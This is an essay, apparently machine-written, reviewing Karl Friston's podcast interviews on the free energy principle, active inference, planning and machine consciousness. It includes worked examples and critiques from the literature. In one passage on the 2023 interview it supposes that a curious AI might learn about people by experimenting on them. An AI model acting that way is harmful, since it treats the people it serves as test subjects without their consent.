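# Karl Friston's podcast interviews on artificial intelligence

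## The Mindscape interview, March 2020: free energy, action and planning

Karl Friston is a British neuroscientist and psychiatrist at University College London. He first became known for statistical methods of analysing brain scans, and is now known mostly for the free energy principle, his claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. The principle has a reputation for being hard to follow. Probably the easiest introduction is his conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Karl Friston on Brains, Predictions, and Free Energy*, released on Carroll's Mindscape podcast on 9 March 2020. Carroll restates each idea in plainer words, and Friston corrects him where necessary.

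Friston told Carroll that he came to the theory through patients. He had spent several years in a therapeutic community with 30 people with chronic schizophrenia, and he had adopted Richard Feynman's idea that you understand a thing only if you can build it. So he wanted to simulate behaviour, including behaviour that goes wrong. He also recalled that as a small boy he watched woodlice gather in the shade and thought they were avoiding the sun on purpose. Then he realised that they would end up in the same places if they simply moved faster when warm.

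Artificial intelligence hardly comes up in the ninety-minute interview. Machine learning appears mainly as the field that calls free energy, with its sign reversed, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The interview is relevant because Friston defines planning in it and later applies that definition to machines.

### Surprise, free energy and the Markov blanket

The theory starts from a generative model, a probabilistic description of how hidden causes produce observations. Suppose an agent faces two boxes, left and right, with a prize in one of them. In its model, the prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an arrow on the wall points to the prize 80% of the time.

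The agent looks, and the arrow points left. Under the model, that observation had a probability of one half. Surprise is the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Friston thinks the technical sense is close to the everyday one. Lundh (2026) is more careful in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook that Friston wrote with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo. Lundh notes that people welcome pleasant surprises, while the mathematical quantity measures only how improbable something was.

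With two boxes anyone can work out the surprise. With a realistic model one would have to sum over every possible state of the world, which is out of the question. Variational free energy gets round this:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ the hidden state (where the prize is) and $q(s)$ the agent's current belief about it. The last term is the surprise. The term before it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never smaller than surprise. The first expression for $F$ does not require the impossible sum.

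Suppose the agent has seen the arrow but still believes 50–50. Its free energy is then 0.92. If it moves to 80–20 in favour of the left box, free energy falls to 0.69, which equals the surprise, and no further change of belief can lower it. On Friston's account, perception is this process of changing beliefs to reduce free energy. A brain that can only approximate Bayes' rule stops at a value above the minimum.

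Carroll, a physicist, asked how this relates to the free energy of thermodynamics, the energy available to do work. Friston answered that the equation is the same once you drop Boltzmann's constant, but that the entropy in it belongs to beliefs and not to the molecules of the brain. An agent minimising its current free energy keeps its beliefs as spread out as the data allow, a kind of Occam's razor. Later in the conversation he said that with the constant restored the two quantities "are the same thing". *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) gives what looks like a safer answer, that they are different, because lowering variational free energy raises the entropy of the beliefs and usually lowers the entropy of the states that encode them.

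Friston said all of this depends on dividing the universe into a thing and everything else. The boundary is the Markov blanket, which consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Inside and outside are independent given the blanket, meaning that if you already know the state of the blanket, you learn nothing more about the outside from the state of the inside. In a single cell, the membrane can serve as the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it as the active states. Carroll asked whether a hurricane has a Markov blanket. Friston said no, and that this was irritating. He thought candle flames don't have one either because they don't last long enough, but he was unsure about an eternal flame and called the matter an outstanding challenge.

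Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle to Hamilton's principle of least action and grant that, as mathematics, it cannot be falsified. It yields a testable claim only when someone specifies a generative model for a particular creature.

Active inference applies the free energy principle to perception, action and planning. An agent whose predictions don't match its sensations can change the predictions, or it can change the world until the predictions come true. Carroll offered the example of moving a hand, in which the brain deliberately predicts the wrong position for the hand, then moves the hand there instead of correcting the prediction. Friston was delighted with the example and traced the idea to nineteenth-century ideomotor theory, which was used at the time to explain stage hypnotism. On that account, people who believe their arm is floating will lift it by reflex.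 The brain must also turn down the evidence that the hand is still at rest, or the belief will give way before the hand moves. Friston suggested that a failure to do so might explain why people with Parkinson's disease struggle to start a movement. When Carroll asked whether anyone had verified this in the brain, Friston said yes and pointed to spinal reflexes, but he added a little later that there is "massive debate" about the implementation.

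### The dark room

About halfway through the interview, Carroll observed that he sometimes looks for new experiences. He then asked why creatures don't find a dark room and stay in it if they minimise surprise.

In his reply, Friston distinguishes present observations from future ones. The present observation is fixed, so the agent can only adjust its beliefs to fit it. An action not yet taken could lead to a range of observations, and the agent has to average over them. According to Friston, this averaging reverses how the agent should treat uncertainty. Beliefs about the present should stay as open as the data permit, while the best actions are the ones that will reduce uncertainty. A creature that plans therefore minimises expected free energy, which makes it curious.

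The formula, in the form that *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) has it, with the notation trimmed, is:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big]\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big]$$

$\pi$ is a course of action. The first term is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expects its beliefs to change once it sees what happens. The second is the expected log preference, where $p_C$ is a probability distribution over observations that represents the agent's goals by giving high probability to the observations it wants. Both terms have a minus sign, so $G$ is low when the agent expects to learn a lot, to get outcomes it prefers, or both.

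In the boxes example, before the agent has looked at anything, its uncertainty about the prize is 0.69 nats. It can glance at the arrow or at a blank stretch of wall. Whichever way the arrow points, the agent's belief afterwards will be 80–20, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.50. Looking at the arrow therefore gains about 0.19 nats, and looking at the wall gains nothing. If the agent has no preference between the two, it looks at the arrow. If looking at the arrow is unpleasant or tiring, it still does so, provided this lowers the expected log preference by less than 0.19. Since preferences are logarithms of probabilities, the agent chooses the arrow unless its preferences make the sight of the wall more than about 1.21 times as probable as either sight of the arrow.

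That sum covers only the glance. An agent looking one move further would also count the prize, as any sensible planner would, since it will find the prize 80% of the time by following the arrow and 50% of the time by guessing. Expected free energy differs from ordinary decision theory because the agent would accept a penalty of up to 0.19 for the glance even if it had no interest in the prize. In ordinary decision theory, information is worth nothing unless it can improve an outcome you care about. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) identifies this term as an especially notable difference from the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under incomplete information.

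Carroll was not quite satisfied, and asked "how innocent is that move" from minimising surprise to minimising the surprise one expects in future. Friston said that in a minimal sense creatures do both, then went on to discuss viruses. I don't think that answered the question, and the technical literature supports Carroll's doubt.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, posted the following month, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) showed that expected free energy is not simply free energy projected into the future. The projection they considered more natural discourages exploration. The two quantities differ by the information-gain term, so the curiosity comes from the choice of formula and not from minimising free energy itself. Friston and colleagues later derived expected free energy from the assumption that random fluctuations in an agent's own states are vanishingly small, and they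 state that, unlike variational free energy, it is not a bound on surprise. In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) does without expected free energy and derives both perception and action from a single divergence. The matter was still unsettled in June 2026, when *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) noted that existing methods mostly rely on specialised procedures such as tree search and dynamic programming, although the free energy principle implies that plans should be chosen by inference.

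Two months after the interview, the psychologists Sun and Firestone published *The Dark Room Problem*, which reviews the available replies. An older reply, which appears in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise is always relative to a model, and most creatures have models on which sitting in a dark room would be very surprising. Lundh still finds this sufficient, and points out that some animals do live in caves. Sun and Firestone object that it explains too much. It would explain dancing by saying that people predict they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against a theory that allows this kind of explanation.

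Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied to Sun and Firestone in *Controlled Optimism*. They argued that creatures hold optimistic predictions with great confidence, for instance that their blood sugar will be adequate even in a famine, and act to make them true. In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone objected that what counts as optimistic depends on what you want, and the theory was supposed to replace wants with predictions. They also gave a good counterexample, that someone who predicts they will drink too much tonight may ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drive action, the prediction ought to make that person drink more.

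In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied as Friston had to Carroll, that minimising expected free energy makes an agent leave the room to learn. They conceded that this might not explain rollercoasters and poetry. Sun and Firestone asked whether the agent is supposed to minimise over a day, a lifetime or some other period. They also raised the case of a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, with little time left to use whatever the trip teaches.

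The boxes show that curiosity draws an agent out of the dark room only as long as it expects to learn something outside. Once it expects to learn nothing there, the information term is zero and its choice depends entirely on its preferences, which somebody has to put into the model. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) describes this kind of planning as a notational variant of Bayesian decision theory, so long as an outcome's utility equals the logarithm of its prior probability. Friston's answer to the dark room therefore depends on building curiosity and goals into the score, because the free energy principle alone supplies neither.

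### Thermostats, viruses and planners

The most useful part of the interview came when Friston dodged Carroll's question by asking how a person differs from a virus.

Friston began with something simpler, a moon rock, which just sits in one state. A thermostat does a little more. One can describe it as having a prior belief about what the temperature should be and acting to remove the prediction error, though it doesn't know what temperature is. Viruses, for Friston, have "all the mechanical finesse of a thermostat". They are very good at what they do, but they act in the moment, without imagination. He thought possibly 99% of human physiology works the same way.

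Other creatures have generative models that extend into the future, and can predict the consequences of actions they have not taken. They can carry out only one of the actions they imagine, so they have to select one, whereas a thermostat has nothing to select from. Friston thought this selection must have something to do with free will. When he later discusses machines, he uses "agent" to mean a system that chooses among actions in this way, using a model of their consequences.

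Friston uses "belief" for any probability distribution that a system's states can encode, so even the thermostat has beliefs in his sense. Lundh doubts that a bacterium can have beliefs about how likely events are, which seems right in the ordinary sense of the word. But this line depends on whether a system has beliefs about what would happen if it did this or that, and the thermostat has none.

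Carroll asked where in evolution planning begins and proposed cats, though he thought only one of his two might qualify. Ariel seems to work out what would happen if she did something, while Caliban lives in the moment. Friston wouldn't name a point. He compared the question to asking how many grains of sand make a pile, a vagueness he also accepts for consciousness. He noted that standard mathematical descriptions of a thermostat-like system include the rate at which its error is changing, which gives the system a very small amount of information about the next instant.

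A thermostat-like device placed in front of the two boxes could respond to the arrow if the arrow happened to be in view. It would have no basis for turning to look for the arrow, because looking has value only when possible futures are compared. But an engineer could add a reflex that turns the device towards arrows, and from the outside it would then look like a planner, much as the woodlice looked as if they were avoiding the sun. A single piece of behaviour therefore can't show whether a system plans in Friston's sense. One has to vary the situation or look inside the system to find out whether it chose by comparing possible futures.

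## The Lex Fridman interview, May 2020: what general AI would need

Eleven weeks after the Mindscape conversation, Friston talked to Lex Fridman, who has a background in machine learning and wanted to hear about machines. Fridman released the interview on 28 May 2020 as *Karl Friston*, episode 99 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which he then still called the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. The first forty minutes or so are mostly about brain scanning. In the next forty, which are about the free energy principle, Friston explained what he thought machine learning lacked and what a general AI would need.

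### The oil drop and the tadpole

Friston started with a drop of oil in a glass of water. It has an inside, an outside and a surface between them (its Markov blanket), and it stays that way. In his view, it must therefore behave as if it were minimising free energy. He added that you could even say the drop has correctly inferred that it is a passive, non-living oil drop in a bowl of water.

He then asked Fridman how the drop differs from a tadpole. Fridman suggested mortality, though he wasn't sure, and then movement. "You've nailed it," said Friston, provided the movement comes from inside. The activity inside the sun is uncoordinated and averages out, so the sun can't propel itself. A tadpole's internal activity is organised enough to push it in one direction. As it swims towards a chemical, what it senses changes, and this affects where it swims next. Friston thinks movement, which for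 him includes speaking and secreting, is the only way anything can change the world.

A tadpole can also test a hypothesis, so if it hypothesizes that it's the kind of thing that likes food, it can go and eat some. Friston connected this with the "enactive" view of intelligence, on which a mind works by acting on the world through a body. He thought the idea had spread through robotics and perhaps into problems where a camera has to move to see. But he said deep learning "simply hasn't contended with this issue", because people with big data assume they can see everything without going anywhere. Fridman asked whether current machine learning was more like the oil drop. Friston agreed, except that this oil drop gets to see nearly all the data it needs.

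### Two conditions for general AI

When Fridman turned to consciousness, Friston said that he wasn't sure he was licensed to answer and that a qualified philosopher would do better. He repeated that a virus doesn't plan, but thought that an ant seems to have a purpose and "talks to its friends" while foraging. This led him to two conditions for a machine: it must act, and it must have a generative model of the future that depends on which action it takes.

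Friston's example of such a model was the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data into a few hidden variables and regenerate the data from them. Engineers train it by minimising variational free energy, so the mathematics is the same as in his theory. But an ordinary one doesn't model actions, so it couldn't plan in the sense Friston had described to Carroll.

He gave these as conditions for being "a contender for a conscious artifact" or a general AI, as if the two went together, but they may not. A machine could perhaps do most intellectual work without experiencing anything, and a mouse may well be conscious even though it can do little intellectual work. The conditions are easier to accept for general AI, since a system that can't predict the results of its actions will do badly at any task with several steps. If speaking counts as moving, though, a machine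 could meet the first condition without a body, because sending a chess move to a server would presumably count too.

Game-playing programs were already doing this. Six months before the interview, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero turns the board or screen into an internal state. It then takes a hypothetical move and predicts the next internal state, the immediate reward, the eventual outcome and the moves worth trying after that. It repeats this to search through possible futures before it plays, running 800 simulations for each move in a board game and 50 for each decision in an Atari game. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had them, at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a record across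 57 Atari games.

By May 2020, MuZero was already well known, and it acted and compared the consequences of its actions. Whether it met Friston's second condition depends on how strictly you read "generative model", because MuZero doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like, only what matters for choosing a move. But Friston wanted the generative model for planning, and MuZero plans extremely well without predicting observations, so a model of consequences seems to be enough for that.

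Friston's complaint was fair to the systems he named, which learn from a fixed collection of pictures or text, but it was too broad as a description of "current machine learning". He left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, although Fridman had mentioned Go earlier in the conversation. Part of the complaint still applies to reinforcement learning systems such as MuZero. MuZero produced its own data, but it needed 20 billion frames of play to reach its record Atari scores. Its search also doesn't reward a move for what the system would learn from it about the game, whereas Friston's tadpole goes looking for the right data.

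### Writing down an artefact

Fridman suggested that complicated plans might require self-awareness. Friston was about to discuss this when he remembered that he had never said what the free energy principle is good for. By itself, he said, it is "as vacuous as most tautological theories". Things exist because they minimise their free energy, and they minimise it because they exist. He compared the principle to natural selection, which he called beautiful and undeniably true but no help in explaining why you have legs and eyes.

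Friston finds it useful because nobody can calculate free energy without a generative model. An engineer can therefore start by describing the thing they want as a generative model, then work out the gradient of its free energy (how the free energy changes as each quantity changes), and build a computer and a robot that follow the gradient downhill.

The two boxes from the Mindscape section show how little mathematics this takes. The whole model is two numbers: the prize is in the left box with probability 50%, and the arrow is right 80% of the time. Suppose the arrow points left, and let $q$ be the machine's belief that the prize is on the left. Then

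$$F(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.4} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.1}, \qquad \frac{dF}{dq} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln 4$$

Here 0.4 is the probability that the prize is on the left and the arrow points left, and 0.1 is the probability that the prize is on the right but the arrow points left. At $q = 0.5$ the gradient is −1.39, so raising $q$ lowers the free energy. A machine that keeps adjusting $q$ to lower the free energy stops at $q = 0.8$, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule.

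This is why Friston called the job mathematically easy. He said the hard part is writing down the generative model. For a household robot, someone has to find the equivalents of 50% and 80% for everything that might be in the house, how each thing would look, and how the robot's actions would affect it. Someone also has to specify the robot's preferences and, if it is to plan, a score for possible futures, such as expected free energy.

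The difficulty remained five years later. *AXIOM* (2025), a paper from Verses, a company Friston works with, notes that researchers usually design active inference models for a single task. The AXIOM system builds most of its own model. Its designers supply only some general assumptions, for instance that a picture consists of objects, that objects move in a few simple ways, and that they rarely affect each other. The system adds a component when the existing ones can't explain its observations, and later merges redundant ones.

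On ten simple games of coloured shapes that the team made for the purpose, AXIOM did better than popular reinforcement learning systems when each had only 10,000 steps to learn in. The result supports Friston's side of the argument about data, but the team had not tried the system on complicated control tasks. AXIOM learns some of what researchers would otherwise set by hand, though in most of the games it scored higher when they set how close two objects must be to interact than when it learned the distance itself.

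### Self-awareness and the pile of sand

Friston then returned to self-awareness, which he didn't think planning alone would produce. He said most people he knows would deny that a goldfish is self-aware, argue about whether their favourite cat is, and have no doubt that their mother is.

Friston started from the premise that a generative model has to suit the world its owner lives in. A person's world consists largely of other people, and the easiest way to predict them is to assume that they are the same kind of creature as oneself. But when two similar creatures are in a room and one is talking, each has to work out whether it is the one talking. He described the sense of self as the hypothesis "it's me and not you", which a person alone on Mars or a feral child in the jungle wouldn't need. He put conversation at the other extreme, because each speaker needs a model of the other's model,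 if only to know when to stop talking.

This is a good explanation of why social creatures distinguish themselves from others of their kind, but it's less convincing for the lone astronaut on Mars. She still has to know whether the ground is shaking or her legs are, and whether the view changed because something moved or because she turned her head. She needs some distinction between what she causes and what she doesn't. Friston could say that this falls short of self-awareness, but then he would need to define it, and he had just told Fridman that there would be pressure to commit to a definition.

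On this argument, an engineer who wanted to build a self-aware machine might raise it among others like it, in situations where it isn't obvious who did what. Interacting with copies of itself wouldn't be enough. MuZero learned Go by playing against itself, and nobody thinks this made it self-aware. Friston's account is consistent with this, because Go players take strict turns, so it is always clear who moved.

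Fridman hoped for a line beyond which one could call a being conscious. Friston said he had always assumed someone would eventually draw it, until a philosopher taught him about vagueness some four months before the interview. His example, as with Carroll, was a pile of sand, where no single grain makes the difference between a pile and not a pile. "Conscious" may be vague in the same way, and if so, it is a mistake to ask exactly where consciousness begins. Friston still thought a system that plans is much closer to the line, "if that line were ever to exist".

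Planning itself looks vague in the same way. Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search in Atari games to a single simulation, and it still played well. With one simulation, MuZero doesn't compare futures and just plays the move its trained network ranks highest. It does plan with fifty simulations, but there is no obvious number in between where planning begins. The clear cases are still clear, but a test for machine consciousness based on planning shouldn't be expected to give a yes or no for every system.

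### Can the principle be wrong?

Friston had granted much of what his critics say about the principle when he called it vacuous. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still gives generality as the core criticism. Mangalam makes the objection at length in *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025), a polemic against the wider idea that brains perform Bayesian inference. Mangalam complains that when a result goes against the theory, its defenders adjust the prior beliefs in the model or move to another level of analysis. In one case, recordings from single neurons in macaques failed to show an expected effect of repeating a stimulus. Defenders of predictive coding, the theory that brain areas exchange predictions and errors, replied that the effect might appear at another scale or in other tasks. Like earlier critics, Mangalam holds that the free energy principle can accommodate virtually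 any result.

Friston replies that a specific generative model can still turn out false. He and his colleagues point out that you can't learn how to throw a ball from the principle of least action either, but you can use it to simulate a particular throw.

The comparison with physics has critics. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) agrees that nobody can test the free energy principle, but points out that the principle of least action could have failed if most physical systems had not fit it. Radomski and Dołęga (2024), in *Forced Friends*, also reject the idea that Friston's principle is the new Hamilton's principle. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conservation laws, might be a better comparison. No experiment can refute a theorem, so this comparison fits what Friston told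 Fridman. But he didn't always present the principle that way. It first appeared as a theory of the brain, as *On Bayesian mechanics* recalls, and it is reasonable for critics to ask such a theory for predictions.

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, looked for evidence for the free-energy principle in living neurons (*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, 2023). They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish of electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the 32 electrodes followed the first source 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The task was like picking out one voice at a noisy party, and over 100 sessions groups of neurons came to respond to one source or the other.

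The team fitted a model to the first ten sessions and used it to predict the other ninety. The predicted connection strengths matched those estimated from the later recordings to within a squared error of 4%, which corresponds to a deviation of up to 20%. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted learning, as the model predicted. The team couldn't measure the synapses directly, so they inferred the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of model. Still, the prediction could have failed. Isomura and colleagues say that merely fitting the data would have proved little, because the principle can arguably describe any biological data.

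It isn't clear what would have been refuted if the prediction had failed. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* finds that the principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims. Predictive coding, for example, follows only if you also assume a hierarchical model, beliefs in the form of separate bell curves, a particular approximation to the free energy and a particular way of minimising it. A failed prediction could count against any of these assumptions. According to the article, this isn't fatal as long as researchers can check the assumptions in each application.

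Like the oil drop, the rat neurons had no influence on what came next, because the pulses arrived in the same sequence whatever the cells did. The experiment therefore supports a model of perception and learning, but leaves open whether the free energy approach is right about planning, which Friston thought general AI needed. Engineers can test the claim about planning more directly by building machines as he proposed and seeing whether they outperform machines like MuZero.

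### Brain-computer interfaces and AI risk

Fridman had recently visited Neuralink, a company that develops brain implants, and asked about brain-computer interfaces. Friston was ambivalent. He liked experiments in which people wear magnetic sensors that press on their bellies and, after a few weeks, take their new sense of direction for granted. But the interfaces he knew of carried only bits per second, which he compared to very slow Morse code. He likened controlling a brain through an implant to controlling the weather with satellites, and suspected that a device would have to evolve together with a brain to become part of it.

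The closest Friston came to a warning about technology was saying that it might not work. Neither man mentions AI risk, AI safety or how people would keep control of a general AI in the transcript. The podcast's outline of the episode has no chapter on these subjects either.

At the end of the interview, Fridman asked about the meaning of life, and Friston answered that people act to fulfil their beliefs about what kind of creature they are. He said they get these beliefs as children, usually from bedtime stories, and that his own were a mixture of Einstein and Sherlock Holmes. A machine built to his recipe would get its beliefs from whoever wrote its generative model and would act to make them come true, but Fridman didn't ask what would happen if the writer got them wrong.

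## The Machine Learning Street Talk interviews, 2020 to 2025

Machine Learning Street Talk is a podcast for people who work on AI. In the show's *Why Every Brain Metaphor in History Has Been Wrong* (2026), its host said that Friston had been on more times than anyone could count. Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar ask him more technical questions than Carroll or Fridman did. The show's notes record their questions better than his answers, so on several points the best guide to his position is a paper he wrote.

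### December 2020: beliefs and backpropagation

The first interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Karl Friston* (2020), came out on 13 December. Scarfe, Duggar and their co-host Connor Leahy began by asking whether prediction is enough for intelligence. Friston had told Fridman in May that a general AI must also act and foresee the results of its actions. Foreseeing those results is itself prediction, so the answer depends on whether "prediction" includes working out what would happen if you acted differently.

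They went on to the balance between accuracy and flexibility. One can also write free energy as

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big]}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln p(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity measures how far the agent's new belief is from its old one, and accuracy measures how well the new belief explains the observation. In the two-box example with the arrow pointing left, an agent that becomes certain the prize is on the left explains the arrow better than one that stops at 80%. But its complexity is also higher, and its free energy is 0.92 instead of 0.69, which is as bad as ignoring the arrow.

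The episode's outline includes a question about "an alpha to tip the scales", with both "absolutely not" and "absolutely yes" as answers. The alpha would presumably be a weight on one of the two terms. If complexity counted double, the agent would stop at 67% instead of the answer Bayes' rule gives. That might still be sensible if the arrow were less reliable than the agent's model assumes.

The main contrast with ordinary machine learning was between belief-free and belief-based schemes. A belief-free scheme learns which actions are rewarded. In the box example, it would keep a score for each response to each direction of the arrow. After enough rounds, it would follow the arrow and win 80% of the time without ever representing where the prize is. A belief-based scheme first infers where the prize probably is, then chooses what to do.

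With one arrow, both schemes eventually perform equally well. With ten independent arrows, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and a belief-free learner that keeps a separate score for each needs a lot of practice. The belief-based agent only has to count the arrows pointing each way. If it has seen two arrows and both point left, there is a 94% probability that the prize is on the left. The agent can also use its belief to decide when to look again. A third arrow provides 0.19 nats of information if the first two disagree, and less than 0.05 if they agree.

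Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston compared active inference with reinforcement learning in *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2021), using a small grid game with a goal and a hole in the ice. Their active inference agent explored to reduce its uncertainty. It could also develop preferences from what it observed when the game offered no reward, whereas standard reinforcement learning needs a reward signal. Sajid and colleagues expected active inference to extend to harder problems if someone could write down suitable generative models, which Friston had told Fridman was the difficult part.

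However, other approaches also use beliefs. In the standard theory of planning under incomplete information, the agent also chooses using a probability distribution over hidden states, and a neural network with a memory can learn to carry much the same information. In their description of the episode on Machine Learning Street Talk's page, the hosts say active inference differs by "moving away from goal-directed optimisation". That seems wrong, or at least misleading, because an active inference agent has goals in the form of preferred observations, and it optimises expected free energy.

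Towards the end they discussed a "positive" connection with backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation measures the error at a network's output and works backwards to find how much each connection contributed. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next and corrects itself using nearby errors. Under some conditions the two methods change the connections in nearly the same way, so the brain might get the benefits of backpropagation without sending an error signal back through the whole network. Friston also gave an invited talk that year at Beyond BackPropagation, a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

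In *Brain-Inspired Computational Intelligence via Predictive Coding* (2023), Salvatori, Friston and colleagues argued for predictive coding as an alternative to backpropagation, which they said requires a lot of computation and has trouble quantifying uncertainty. On ordinary chips, though, predictive coding usually has to run for several steps on each example before it settles, which cancels much of the saving in computation.

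### March 2022: consciousness in silicon

Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. KARL FRISTON 2.0* (2022) is two hours and 42 minutes long. About four minutes of it concern whether anyone could recreate consciousness "in silico" and whether the result would have qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red).

Friston's *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) argues that everything alive performs some kind of inference, so inference alone can't be what makes a creature conscious. A conscious creature also infers what would follow from the things it could do, which gives its inference depth in time. Friston describes consciousness as "nothing more than inference about my future". This account doesn't require carbon, so a silicon machine that made such inferences ought to count as conscious.

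If so, MuZero is an awkward case, because it compares possible futures before making a chess move and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Friston could reply that those are the game's futures, whereas his definition refers to *my* future. A chess program doesn't predict whether it will go on existing, and its moves don't affect whether it will.

This may be why he later became more doubtful about computers. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes on the September 2025 interview, he suggested that real consciousness might need "mortal" computation, in which a machine's body and mind are inseparable. The term comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who imagined chips that differed so much that what one had learned would not work on any other and would be lost when that chip failed. An ordinary program is immortal in this sense, because anyone can stop it, copy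 it to another machine and start it again. Ororbia and Friston developed Hinton's idea in *Mortal Computation* (2023).

The argument combines two properties, having a stake in one's own survival and being impossible to copy, but a system can have one without the other. A robot that has to find its own electricity has something like a stake, even if its software is backed up every night. An analogue chip that sorts holiday photos might be impossible to copy and have no stake in anything. If consciousness is inference about one's own future, the robot is the better candidate, and it could run on a conventional processor. Friston would need another reason to think that copying matters.

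In the 2026 special edition, another guest, Joscha Bach, argues that the world of Minecraft is the same on a Mac and a PC, and that a mind could likewise be a pattern that runs on different hardware. The host, following the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, objects that the voltages and electrons in the two machines behave quite differently, and that the machines are doing the same thing only in our description. Friston could not easily use this objection, because he puts cells, brains and thermostats under one principle, and someone could say that they, too, are the same only in our description.

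Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answered the related charge of confusing the map with the territory in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They treat the principle as a theory of how to model things that themselves look like models of their surroundings. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the principle less useful here, because a theory of how we may describe a machine can't by itself establish whether the machine feels anything.

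### 2023: ChatGPT and enactivism

Friston returned in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, for a special edition of almost three hours. The episode centered on *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), a white paper in which Friston and colleagues propose networks of people and machines that exchange beliefs, instead of one large system that does everything.

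A machine-made summary of the episode, *Intelligence 3.0*, gives a rough idea of the conversation, though its wording may not be Friston's. According to the summary, the speakers discussed the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks humans are special because they choose their own actions. The summary then sharply distinguishes people from a very clever thermostat because people have autonomy and can plan. If Friston made that distinction, he was firmer than he had been with Carroll, when he compared the beginning of planning to a pile of sand. By that standard, evolution belongs with the thermostat, since it accumulates information without planning.

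The summary contrasts ChatGPT, which generates content, with systems that generate beliefs. A satnav works out where you are and when you will arrive, while ChatGPT produces more of the kind of material it learned from. The contrast is not entirely clean, because a program may need to infer something about a writer's subject to continue the text well. The summary also says that curious machines would be curious about us, because we are part of their world, and it treats this as a condition for sharing beliefs. This raises a safety question, because a curious machine could also learn about people by experimenting on them, and curiosity alone wouldn't stop it.

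Machine Learning Street Talk released *Autopoitic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle* on 5 September 2023. Friston appeared with Christopher Buckley and Maxwell Ramstead, his colleagues at VERSES (VERSES, *Autopoietic Enactivism and the Free Energy Principle*, 2024). Autopoietic enactivism is the view that a living thing continually produces the parts that keep it going, and that its mind arises from this activity. Many enactivists distrust talk of internal models and information, which make up Friston's theory.

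Ramstead argued that the disagreement is mostly verbal, because minimising free energy under a generative model is mathematically equivalent to maximising entropy under a set of constraints, and enactivists already describe organisms as sets of constraints that sustain themselves. Duggar also defended the theory. He said that enactivists seem to get upset when anyone links an organism's organisation to a structure such as a Markov blanket, but that nobody has to think of the blanket as a fixed set of molecules, since a cell membrane gains and loses them all the time.

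Some enactivists raise an objection that the equivalence doesn't answer. *The Problem of Meaning* reports their argument that living systems learn in ways that depend on their particular history, and that systems minimising free energy do not. The article examines an enactive proposal to build artificial agents that get their values from their own self-sustaining habits of sensing and acting. In the method Friston describes in the Fridman interview, an engineer writes the preferences into the model. AXIOM shows that a machine can build much of its own model, but learning what the world is like is easier than coming to care about some of it. If the enactive project succeeded, the engineer would also have less control over what the machine cared about.

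### January 2024: does AI have agency?

Friston appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk's *DOES AI HAVE AGENCY?* (2024) with Riddhi Pitliya, a doctoral student at Oxford who also worked with him at VERSES. The hosts say in their introduction that agency arises from minimising surprise, particularly when an organism appears to plan many steps ahead. This conflates minimising surprise with planning, which Friston had separated when speaking to Carroll, since a virus minimises surprise without planning.

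He and his colleagues give a more exact account in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), where a "particle" means anything with a Markov blanket. In what they call strange particles, unlike some others, the active states influence the internal states only through the sensory states. You can describe such a particle as inferring its own actions, as you might work out from the feeling in your arm and the sight of your hand that you have just waved. Friston and his colleagues say this gives it apparent autonomy or agency.

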